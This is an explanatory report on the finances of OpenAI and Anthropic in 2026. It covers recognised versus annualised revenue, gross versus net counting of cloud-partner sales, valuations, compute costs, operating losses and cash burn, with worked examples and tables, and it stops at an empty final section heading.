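# Revenue, valuation and unrealised gains at OpenAI and Anthropic

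## How OpenAI and Anthropic are paid for

OpenAI and Anthropic are San Francisco companies that build large AI models and sell access to them. OpenAI, founded in 2015, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI staff, makes the Claude models. Both companies need enormous amounts of compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, to train models and then run them for customers. For most of their history, they have spent more than customers paid them, and investors have covered the difference.

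Investors fund OpenAI and Anthropic by buying shares or lending them money. A share is a unit of ownership, so someone who holds one percent of a company's shares has a claim on one percent of whatever it pays its owners, or of the price if the whole company is sold. Shareholders usually also get some votes. The company never has to repay money it raises by selling shares. It must repay a loan, normally with interest, but the lender gets no ownership. Anthropic has also made heavy use of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares on terms agreed in advance.

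A private company raises money in funding rounds, in which it sells new shares to a limited group of investors at an agreed price. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a May 2026 round that valued the company at $965 billion, according to *Anthropic’s confidential S-1 signals summer AI IPO race could heat up fast* (Garfinkle, 2026). A stock market listing opens the shares to the general public. The company usually sells a large batch of new shares when it lists (the initial public offering, or IPO), and the shares then trade on an exchange. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

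### What they sell and who owns them

OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions to individuals and firms. It also charges developers and businesses by usage when their own software sends requests to its models. According to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, more than 100 million users pay, and business and consumer sales each make up about half of revenue. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, puts the business share somewhat above half. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August it said they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). That is about a fiftieth of the company's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a year), which was near $50 billion at the end of September.

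OpenAI is private, so it does not have to publish a list of its owners. When it reorganised in October 2025, it announced that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's board, held about 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. OpenAI has sold new shares since, so those percentages are somewhat out of date.

Anthropic also sells subscriptions and model access, but focuses more on business customers than OpenAI does. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) cites the company's filing, which shows that by the end of September more than 11,900 business customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 had each brought in more than $10 million. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.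 Many customers buy Claude through an account they already have with a cloud provider, which keeps a fee. Such sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue over those nine months.

Two of those cloud providers are also large owners. Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic at the listing and Google held 13.4%, according to the final prospectus, the document a company must publish when it offers shares to the public, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Their shares have the same financial rights as ordinary shares but no votes, according to an earlier version of the prospectus, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company organised by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, and a body called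 the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the directors through another special class. Neither special class has any claim on money.

### Revenue, profit, cash and valuation

News reports tend to conflate four measures. Revenue is the value of what a company sold in a period. Profit is revenue minus the costs that accounting rules assign to that period, and it has several versions that include different costs. Cash is the money the company can spend. Valuation is a price per share multiplied by the number of shares.

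Anthropic's revenue, losses, cash flow and valuation differed widely in the first half of 2026. Revenue was $16.3 billion, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. The operating loss, which counts the costs of running the business but excludes interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments, was $693 million. The net loss, which includes those items, was $80.7 billion. Over the same six months, operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. In May, investors agreed to value the company at $965 billion.

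So a headline could accurately report either that Anthropic had lost $80.7 billion or that it had generated $3.9 billion. Most of the difference comes from the convertible notes. As the company's shares rose in value, so did the shares that noteholders could one day claim, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a $72.4 billion charge against profit. The charge took no cash out of the company, but it meant that a higher valuation increased the loss Anthropic had to report.

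Smaller items also make profit differ from cash flow. Paying employees in shares is a cost in the accounts, though the company hands over no money. In the third quarter Anthropic booked $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations, more than its operating loss of $567 million for the quarter. But a company that buys its own servers pays for them at once and deducts the cost from profit gradually, over the years it uses them.

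Anthropic generated cash from its operations in the first half of the year and made an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion, excluding pay in shares and non-cash charitable contributions. Under ordinary accounting rules, it made an operating loss for the half-year and again in the third quarter, and it warned investors to expect further losses. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), concludes flatly from the first-half figures that the company is profitable, which is true only of the cash and adjusted measures.

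### How a company can lose money and end the year with more of it

One piece of arithmetic connects a company's losses to its bank balance. It is an identity, meaning that it holds for every company in every period:

> closing cash = opening cash + cash from operations − capital spending + money from new shares and loans

Cash from operations is what customers pay minus what the company spends on staff, rented compute, electricity and other running costs. Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings. The last term is net of loan repayments.

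Take an invented lab that starts the year with $10 billion. Customers pay it $5 billion and its running costs take $11 billion, so cash from operations is minus $6 billion. It spends another $4 billion on servers. During the year it sells new shares for $15 billion and borrows $5 billion. In billions of dollars:

> 10 − 6 − 4 + 20 = 20

The lab has burned $10 billion and doubled its cash. Suppose that in the next year everything is bigger. Operations use $12 billion, servers cost $8 billion, and investors and lenders put in $35 billion:

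> 20 − 12 − 8 + 35 = 35

The lab again ends the year with more cash than it had at the start, despite burning twice as much as in the first year. Without the $35 billion from investors, its balance at the end of the second year would have been zero. The lab's survival therefore depends on new investment, which investors decide each time whether to provide.

Mowshowitz estimates from the prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand. If those two figures are comparable, operations and capital spending together had used only about $10 billion since the company was founded, an eighth of the net loss it reported for the first half of 2026 alone. OpenAI goes through cash much faster. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the company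 expects to burn $45 billion in 2026.

### The position in early December 2026

Anthropic's figures are better documented than OpenAI's. Anthropic reported its third-quarter results in a filing to the American securities regulator and is legally answerable for what it states there, though Rijo points out that the quarterly accounts are unaudited. OpenAI shared its results with investors on a call on 10 November and declined to comment on them publicly. Its figures in the table, also unaudited, come from reporters who spoke to people familiar with the results or, in the case of The Wall Street Journal, saw documents. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects these reports and presents them alongside Anthropic's filing.

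| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | About $10 billion (reported) | $16.96 billion (filed, unaudited) |
| Operating result, same quarter | Adjusted loss of $10.9 billion (reported) | Loss of $567 million; adjusted profit of 15% of revenue (filed, unaudited) |
| Cash | $130 billion, early December (reported, from one unnamed source) | $146.6 billion on 30 September, including a credit line (filed, unaudited) |
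| Valuation | $1.25 trillion, in a round still incomplete (reported) | About $1.5 trillion at the listing price of $83 a share (reported); shares 45% higher on 4 December (market price) |

The revenue figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. OpenAI's $10.9 billion operating loss excludes pay in shares, which came to another $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), relaying the Journal. Including it brings the loss to at least $13.5 billion, which is the figure to compare with Anthropic's $567 million operating result. On adjusted figures, OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, while Anthropic kept 15 cents, or about $2.5 billion in all. Each company chooses what to leave out, so neither comparison is exact, but the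 gap is far too wide to be explained by differences in definition.

The gap in cash between OpenAI and Anthropic is larger than it looks. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) cites a figure of $146.6 billion from Anthropic's filing, which includes money the company could borrow but had not yet borrowed. The figure also predates the listing, in which investors bought $81.3 billion of shares, although Anthropic receives nothing for any shares that existing holders sold in it. A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Fortune that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet, presumably meaning cash and investments that it can quickly sell.

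The valuations are even less certain. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that OpenAI first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion and settled for $1.25 trillion on the $11 billion it had raised by early November. A month later, OpenAI was struggling to fill the rest of the round. Anthropic's valuation depends on which shares one counts. Amazon's 14.6% was worth about $161 billion at the listing price, which implies roughly $1.1 trillion for all the shares then in existence. The $1.5 trillion figure presumably adds shares that noteholders and employees may receive later. With those shares included, Anthropic was worth around $2.2 trillion at the market price in early December.

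At the start of the year, each company was valued at less than $1 trillion. Very little of the rise in their valuations since then has reached them as cash. When Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, it could spend the $65 billion. The other $900 billion was the value of shares that founders, employees and earlier investors already held, and it is not part of the cash identity. How can a higher valuation keep a loss-making company going if it adds no cash?

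## What counts as revenue

Investors deciding whether to put more money into a loss-making company look closely at its sales and sales growth. OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales are reported as either recognised revenue or annualised revenue. For the same company on the same date, annualised revenue can be twice recognised revenue.

Recognised revenue is what a company counts as sales in a period under accounting rules, which in the United States are called generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). Under these rules, a company counts revenue when it delivers the product or service, not when the customer pays. If a customer pays $240 in January for a year's subscription, the company counts $20 a month for twelve months. If a developer pays by usage, the company counts the fee when the developer's software uses the model. Auditors normally check the total once a year.

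Annualised revenue, or the run rate, is recent sales over a short period scaled up to a year. No accounting rule defines it, so each company chooses the period and what to include. Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati use the simplest version, the past month's revenue times twelve, in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023*.

### How growth drives the two apart

Take an invented company whose sales grow by 10% every month and have just reached $100 million a month. In millions of dollars:

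> past twelve months = 100 × (1 + 1/1.1 + … + 1/1.1¹¹) ≈ 750
>
> annualised revenue = 100 × 12 = 1,200
>
> next twelve months, if growth holds = 100 × (1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1¹²) ≈ 2,350

The annualised figure is 60% above the past year's sales and about half of the next year's. It would be an accurate forecast only if growth stopped immediately. Faster growth widens both gaps, and if sales were flat, all three numbers would be the same.

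OpenAI grew at close to this pace in 2025. Its annualised revenue was $6 billion at the end of 2024, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar, cited in Slashdot's *OpenAI CFO Says Annualized Revenue Crosses $20 Billion In 2025*. A year later it was $21.4 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026). Audited revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, which the writer Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The annualised rate at the end of the year was therefore 64% higher than the year's actual revenue.

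Anthropic grew faster, so the gap between its revenue for the year and its year-end run rate was wider. An anonymous *Private Company Research Note* puts its 2025 revenue at about $4.5 billion, against a year-end run rate of $9 billion. The note is a weak source, but its total is plausible. Anthropic's filed figures for the first three quarters of 2025 add up to about $2.6 billion, which leaves $1.9 billion for a fourth quarter that ended at a rate of $9 billion a year.

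Anthropic has now disclosed how it calculates its revenue run rate. It multiplies usage fees from the past 28 days by 13 and adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). A company with $100 million of usage fees in those 28 days and $20 million of monthly subscriptions would report a run rate of $1.54 billion ($1.3 billion plus $240 million). An extra $10 million of usage in the same period would add $130 million to the run rate, whether or not the customers came back. Reuters Breakingviews had published the same formula in May from an unnamed source, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), so Anthropic does not seem to have changed its method just before listing.

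By this formula, Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026. Ehsan calculates that it was about $71 billion a month earlier, and that four times third-quarter revenue is $67.8 billion. Anthropic cautions in the filing that the run rate is not a forecast and can swing with holiday usage. The figure also relies on internal data that no outside party has verified, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

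OpenAI has been less open, declining to tell Forlini how it calculates its annualised revenue. She notes that different companies extrapolate from a quarter, a month or even a single day. Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI combines money from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of usage.

OpenAI's advertising figure of $3 billion a year is an extreme use of this method, because it is based on a single day's sales. That day was Cyber Monday, the Monday after Thanksgiving and one of the busiest days of the year for online shopping. Dividing $3 billion by 365 gives about $8.2 million of ads sold that day. Advertisers pay most when people are most inclined to buy, so an ordinary Monday in February probably brings in less. If the average day brought in half as much, the year's total would be $1.5 billion.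 The business may well have grown a great deal since August, when its annual rate was $1 billion, but we can't tell from Cyber Monday alone how much of the increase is growth and how much is seasonal.

Even a full month's revenue can be misleading. Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, suggests that subscriptions may dip in the summer, outside the academic year, though Zitron calls this speculation and has no data to test it.

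### Sales through a cloud partner

The two companies also differ in how they count revenue from sales made through cloud providers. Suppose a business buys $100 of AI usage through its account with a cloud provider, which keeps $20 and passes on $80. The AI company records $100 of revenue and a $20 cost under gross counting, or $80 of revenue under net counting. If serving the customer costs another $60, profit is $20 either way, but the profit margin is 20% under gross counting and 25% under net counting.

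Accountants choose between the methods by asking whether the AI company is the principal in the sale or an agent. The principal controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product, the accounting professor Francine McKenna explains in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Anthropic regards itself as the principal, so it counts gross revenue. It books the cloud provider's cut as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI considers net revenue more accurate. McKenna says two companies with the same business model can legitimately reach different answers, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the regulator.

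A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that counting revenue net rather than gross would lower the figure by 6% to 10%. The *Private Company Research Note* puts the reduction at 25% to 30%, which it attributes to The Information and to commentary from OpenAI, a competitor. The smaller estimate is more consistent with Anthropic's own disclosures. About 44% of its revenue comes through cloud partners, so net counting would cut total revenue by 6% to 10% if those partners kept between 14% and 23% of what their customers pay. For a cut of 25% to 30%, they would have to keep well over half.

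A reduction of 6% to 10% would have put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue between $15.3 billion and $15.9 billion. OpenAI's was about $10 billion, so the choice of method does not explain Anthropic's lead.

### How $70 billion became $50 billion

In autumn 2026 the same distinction lowered OpenAI's best-known sales figure by about $20 billion. Press reports had put its annualised revenue at $68 billion or $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors the figure was approaching $50 billion.

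*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) cites sources who said the higher figure came from an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's sales for investors who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic. An unnamed source gave a similar account in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026), saying that the $68 billion included partners' gross revenue, while the $50 billion was net.

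Reports disagree about who was responsible for the higher estimate. Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* (2026) attributes it to a miscalculation by investors. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, writes that OpenAI itself had given investors the higher figure a month earlier. Mills writes that the $70 billion was based on information shared with investors, but does not name who calculated it.

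This explanation is possible but leaves much unexplained. If OpenAI's gross figure was $70 billion and its net figure $50 billion, partners were keeping more than a quarter of its gross sales, compared with a tenth or less of Anthropic's. Microsoft may keep a much larger share of its sales of OpenAI's models than cloud providers keep of their Claude sales. The gap is harder to explain if the $68 billion figure dates from mid-August, when OpenAI's annualised revenue was only about to pass $40 billion, according to Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026). Partners' shares would then have to account for a difference of nearly $30 billion.

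The $50 billion run rate fits the other evidence well. OpenAI told investors that its run rate had grown by 77% during the third quarter, which implies about $28 billion at the end of June. If it rose steadily from $28 billion to $50 billion over those three months, OpenAI should have recognised a little under $10 billion in revenue, and it reportedly recognised about $10 billion.

The correction changed how OpenAI compared with Anthropic, though it did not cancel any sale or change OpenAI's accounts. At the end of September, Anthropic's run rate of about $71 billion was almost level with OpenAI's grossed-up $70 billion. With both companies on a net basis, Anthropic's would have been roughly $64 billion to $67 billion, about 30% ahead of OpenAI's.

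### Revenue since 2023

Most of the early figures are annualised, because both companies preferred to announce or leak that measure. In the table, annualised revenue is the latest figure in or near each period, and recognised revenue is the total for the period. Dashes mark missing figures. Figures marked "implied" are calculated from other reported numbers.

| Period | OpenAI, annualised | OpenAI, recognised | Anthropic, annualised | Anthropic, recognised |
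| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $1.6–2 billion (late 2023) | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $3.4 billion (mid-year); $6 billion (year-end) | – | About $1 billion (around year-end, implied) | – |
| First half of 2025 | – | – | $4 billion (July) | $1.2 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $13 billion (August) | – | – | $1.38 billion |
| Full year 2025 | $21.4 billion (year-end) | $13.07 billion | About $9 billion (year-end) | About $4.5 billion (anonymous estimate) |
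| First quarter of 2026 | Over $25 billion (February) | – | Over $30 billion (early April) | $4.73 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About $28 billion (June, implied) | About $6.7 billion (implied) | Over $47 billion (May) | $11.56 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About $50 billion (September) | About $10 billion (reported) | About $71 billion (September, implied) | $16.96 billion |
| After September 2026 | About $50 billion (November) | – | About $81 billion (October) | – |

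Palazzolo and colleagues give a figure of $1.6 billion for OpenAI in late 2023. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) starts from $2 billion for the same period and finds growth of 3.2 times a year up to August 2025. Epoch projected that OpenAI would pass $20 billion by the end of 2025, and it did.

For Anthropic, The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gives the July 2025 figure, and Willison (2026) quotes the company's announcements from the end of 2025 to May 2026. *Anthropic IPO Preview* calculates that the run rate grew about 47-fold in sixteen months to reach $47 billion in May, which implies the figure for around the end of 2024. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) gives revenue for the first quarter of 2026.

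Anthropic passed OpenAI in recognised revenue in the second quarter of 2026, by more than gross counting can explain. Its quarter-on-quarter revenue growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Its run rate was already above $65 billion in the summer and only about $71 billion at the end of September, before rising 14% in October.

### Who Anthropic's customers are

Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, 13 times that of a year earlier, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Much of the growth seems to have come from existing customers. Rijo cites a net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, which means that existing customers were paying about nine times what the same group had paid a year earlier. The number of customers worth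 at least $100,000 a year rose about twelvefold.

Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for a quarter of its revenue over the nine months, or roughly $8.3 billion. On average each paid close to $1.7 billion, so losing one would cut sales by about 5%. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft came to about $14.6 billion, and all three also compete with Anthropic for users.

Nolan reports that Anthropic estimated 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months. These sales can also count towards the run rate. If the same share applied in October, $4 billion to $6 billion of the $81 billion run rate came from customers whom Anthropic might later cut off.

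### OpenAI's plateau

OpenAI's revenue was nearly 50% higher in the third quarter than in the second, and the company told investors that the run rate of its business sales had risen 107%. Growth in its overall run rate then appears to have stopped. The run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and some 20% below the company's own expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini relays. That shortfall implies OpenAI had expected a little over $60 billion.

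The Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model, and said existing customers had not increased their spending. Forlini reports that Google's new Neon model was also taking market share. OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" and pointed to advertising and cybersecurity, but the growth in business sales it cited dates from the third quarter.

Two readings from unnamed sources, calculated by an unpublished method, are weak evidence. The end of November also includes Thanksgiving, when many offices close and usage probably falls. This could hide some growth, but the drop would have to be large to explain a shortfall of more than $10 billion against plan.

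### What an investor can infer

Recognised revenue is better evidence of what customers have bought, especially once auditors have checked it. Investors can compare it between quarters, and between companies after adjusting for whether they count revenue gross or net. But it lags changes in sales. If OpenAI's sales stayed at $50 billion a year throughout the fourth quarter, it would recognise $12.5 billion, still 25% more than in the third quarter, because sales were lower in July and August.

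The run rate reflects such a change sooner. When a company publishes its formula and keeps to it, as Anthropic appears to have done since at least May, changes in the run rate are informative. Its level is less informative, because few of the future sales it implies may be under contract. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst interviewed before the prospectus came out wanted to know how much usage customers had committed to by contract. A run rate does not separate committed from uncommitted usage.

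Neither measure shows how fast sales will grow, which matters most to someone buying shares. In another instalment of its series, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) projected Anthropic's revenue for the next year from its filed history. Assuming the third quarter's slowdown continued gave about $82 billion, while using the slowest of eight growth rates measured from the filing gave $193 billion. Two days after that analysis appeared, Anthropic's run rate stood at $81 billion, so the lower projection now implies almost no further growth. The higher one requires average sales well over twice October's pace. An investor would also need to know how much of that revenue Anthropic could keep after paying for the compute behind it.

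## What the revenue has to cover

Compute is the largest cost at both companies, which use it to serve customers and for training and research. An income statement shows a company's revenue over a period and subtracts these and other costs in turn.

Revenue first has to cover the cost of serving customers. When someone sends a request to Claude or ChatGPT, chips run the model to produce a reply, a process called inference. Inference costs rise as customers use the product more. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of delivering the product, and gross margin is gross profit divided by revenue. If a lab sells $100 of usage and spends $60 on the compute to serve it, its gross margin is 40%. Software companies typically have gross margins of 60% to 80%, according to *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI.

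Spending on compute for training and research depends on the lab's plans rather than on current sales. Under American accounting rules, research generally counts as a cost when it happens, even if the resulting model then earns money for a year. A lab that spends $1 billion on rented chips to train a model in December therefore subtracts the whole $1 billion from that year's profit.

The next costs are staff, whom both companies pay partly in shares, and sales and marketing, which at Anthropic includes the cut that cloud providers keep. Offices, lawyers and administration cost much less. The operating result is revenue minus all these costs.

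Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 costs using press reports from before the prospectus. By its estimate, for each dollar of revenue, Anthropic spent about 60 cents on serving customers, 91 cents on training and research compute, and 64 cents on staff and everything else. In total, it spent $9.7 billion against revenue of $4.5 billion. The estimate implies $6.8 billion of compute for serving, training and research, which is close to the little over $7 billion that Anthropic's later filings suggest.

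OpenAI's gross margin is harder to measure because most ChatGPT users pay nothing. The blogger Philipp Dubach reports in *AI Models Are the New Rebar* that it fell from 40% to 33% in 2025 as inference costs quadrupled to $8.4 billion. But Sevilla and colleagues cite reporting that only about $4.5 billion of this was spent on paying users. If OpenAI counted the cost of serving free users as a marketing expense, its gross margin would be about 65%, though its operating result would be the same.

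### Three results for the same half-year

The table reconciles Anthropic's operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026 with its adjusted profit of $1.6 billion and its $3.9 billion of cash from operations. The filed figures come from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Nolan, Tully, 2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The lines for other operating costs, items added back and timing are the differences between those figures.

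| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue | 16.29 |
| Compute and infrastructure | −8.95 |
| Staff, sales and all other operating costs | −8.03 |
| Operating result | −0.69 |
| Pay in shares and non-cash donations, added back | +2.31 |
| Adjusted operating result | +1.62 |
| Timing of payments and other items | +2.31 |
| Cash from operations | +3.93 |
| Capital spending | −0.48 |
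| Cash left after capital spending | +3.45 |

The costs excluded from the adjusted result used no cash during the half-year. But paying staff in new shares reduces the existing owners' percentage of the company, and staff who received no shares would presumably want higher salaries.

Cash from operations counts money when it arrives or leaves. Anthropic's was $2.3 billion higher than its adjusted profit. Such a gap usually comes from customers who pay in advance, supplier bills not yet due, and interest on money in the bank. Advance payments and unpaid bills both grow with the business, so they add cash only while it keeps growing.

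The operating result best shows whether customers cover the full cost of the business, and the cash figures best show how soon the company will need more money. Anthropic's cash figures looked especially good because it rented nearly all of its compute and had little capital spending. Tully reports that Anthropic now plans to buy the chips for some data centres itself. Cash from operations would exclude the price of those chips, so investors will also need to look at capital spending.

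### Revenue for each dollar of compute

Anthropic divides its revenue by its spending on compute and infrastructure and calls the result "compute efficiency". A ratio of 2 means two dollars of revenue for each dollar of that spending. Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* gives the exact figures for the third quarter of 2026. Figures marked "implied" are calculated from other filed numbers.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Ratio | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin |
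| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.0 billion (implied) | About $3.0 billion (implied) | 0.67 or 0.69 | – | – |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion (implied) | 1.4 (implied) | −$1.67 billion (implied) | −13% |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 | +$974 million | 19% |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.72 | −$567 million | 15% |

At the start of 2025, Anthropic was spending $2.51 on compute for every dollar of sales, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). By late 2025 it was spending almost $1.50, based on Tully's figures of 67 and 69 cents in sales per dollar of compute. Both figures are plausible, since the filed totals for the previous quarter work out to 68 cents. By the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending 48 cents per dollar of sales, and it made what *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) calls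 its first-ever operating profit.

The ratio includes training and research compute, so, as Sacra points out, it is not a gross margin. But if compute makes up nearly all of the direct cost of serving customers, the ratio sets a minimum for the gross margin. Even if Anthropic had used all its second-quarter compute to serve customers, 52% of revenue would have been left. It used some for research, so the true margin must have been higher. PitchBook (2026) estimated about 44% before the prospectus appeared, which now looks too low unless the estimate includes substantial costs other than compute. The same calculation gives a minimum of 42% for the third quarter.

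A ratio above 1 does not guarantee a profit, because revenue also has to cover staff, sales and other expenses. Those took 45 cents of each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, so Anthropic needed a ratio of about 1.82 to break even, but its ratio was 1.72.

Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to compute it had bought at short notice. It normally reserves capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). Demand was higher than expected, so it bought about $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, at prices the filing describes as significantly higher. These contracts made up half of its compute bill for the quarter.

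Anthropic did not disclose how much extra it paid, but at the second quarter's ratio of revenue to compute spending, it would have spent roughly $8.2 billion on compute instead of $9.9 billion. The difference of about $1.7 billion is three times the operating loss. Price cuts also lowered the ratio. According to Nolan, cheaper new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that back raises the ratio only from 1.72 to 1.78, so most of the decline came from the cost of compute.

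The company's explanation is fair but incomplete. Without the $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, even with the expensive compute. Short-notice compute better explains the drop in the adjusted margin from 19% to 15%, since the adjusted result excludes the donation charge. Adjusted profit still rose from $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion. Sacra's nine-month total of $6.6 billion implies that operations brought in about $2.7 billion of cash over the quarter.

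### OpenAI's losses and cash burn

OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. Its audited accounts for 2025 show costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. It lost $1.60 for each dollar of revenue that year. In the third quarter of 2026, its reported adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion. Landymore uses the figure that includes pay in shares, which is $13.5 billion.

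The adjusted loss is closer to the cash OpenAI needs, while the larger figure is closer to what the quarter cost its owners. Pay in shares came to about 26 cents for each dollar of OpenAI's revenue, compared with an estimated 6 or 7 cents at Anthropic, based on the gap between Anthropic's two operating results after donations. Excluding this pay therefore improves OpenAI's results more, relative to revenue.

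On the full measure, OpenAI lost about $1.35 per dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, a modest improvement on 2025, but its total losses have grown enormously. Uber, which lost money for years before turning a profit, accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years, according to Sevilla and colleagues. OpenAI's operating losses for 2025 and the third quarter of 2026 add up to more than that, even excluding the first two quarters of 2026.

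OpenAI's reported figures do not separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of research. If its gross margin was still 33%, it had about $3.3 billion of gross profit in the quarter to cover research, staff and other costs, which were about $14 billion on the adjusted figures. Better margins on existing sales could close only part of that gap, because those costs exceeded OpenAI's total revenue.

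OpenAI's forecast cash burn for 2026 is $45 billion, an average of $11.25 billion a quarter. Forlini describes the total as more than the company had expected. The quarterly average is close to the adjusted loss for the third quarter, so the two leaked figures are broadly consistent. They need not match, because cash burn can include capital spending and advance payments. Anthropic burned no cash in the first half of the year, even after capital spending.

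### Amodei's argument that each model pays for itself

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that annual accounts make AI labs look less healthy than they are. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes his explanation, from a conversation with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. If a lab spends $100 million on training a model in 2023 and the model brings in $200 million in 2024, that model on its own is a good investment. But if the lab also spends $1 billion in 2024 on training a successor, its accounts for that year show a loss of $800 million.

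The table continues the pattern for another year, with each model costing ten times as much as the one before and bringing in twice its training cost. The last row shows the result if the training budget then stops growing.

| Year | Revenue from the previous year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | – | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
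| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |
| 2026 | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion |

A short formula captures the argument. Let *r* be what a model brings in, after the cost of serving customers, for each dollar spent on training it. Let *g* be the number of times larger the next model's training cost is. Then:

> company's result = (r − g) × cost of training the previous model

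A model pays for itself if *r* is greater than 1. The company makes a profit only if *r* is also greater than *g*. In the example *r* is 2 and *g* is 10, so every model pays for itself but the company loses more each year. Once *g* drops below 2, the company becomes profitable. If *r* were below 1, every model would lose money, and so would the company, even if training costs levelled off.

The example leaves out the cost of serving customers. At a gross margin of 40%, the first model's $200 million of revenue leaves only $80 million, less than the $100 million it cost to train. A model that brings in twice its training cost needs a gross margin of 50% to recover that cost, before the lab pays for staff or sales. Anthropic's reported gross margin was below 50% in 2025 and above 50% in the second quarter of 2026.

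### GPT-5 and the 2026 Claude models

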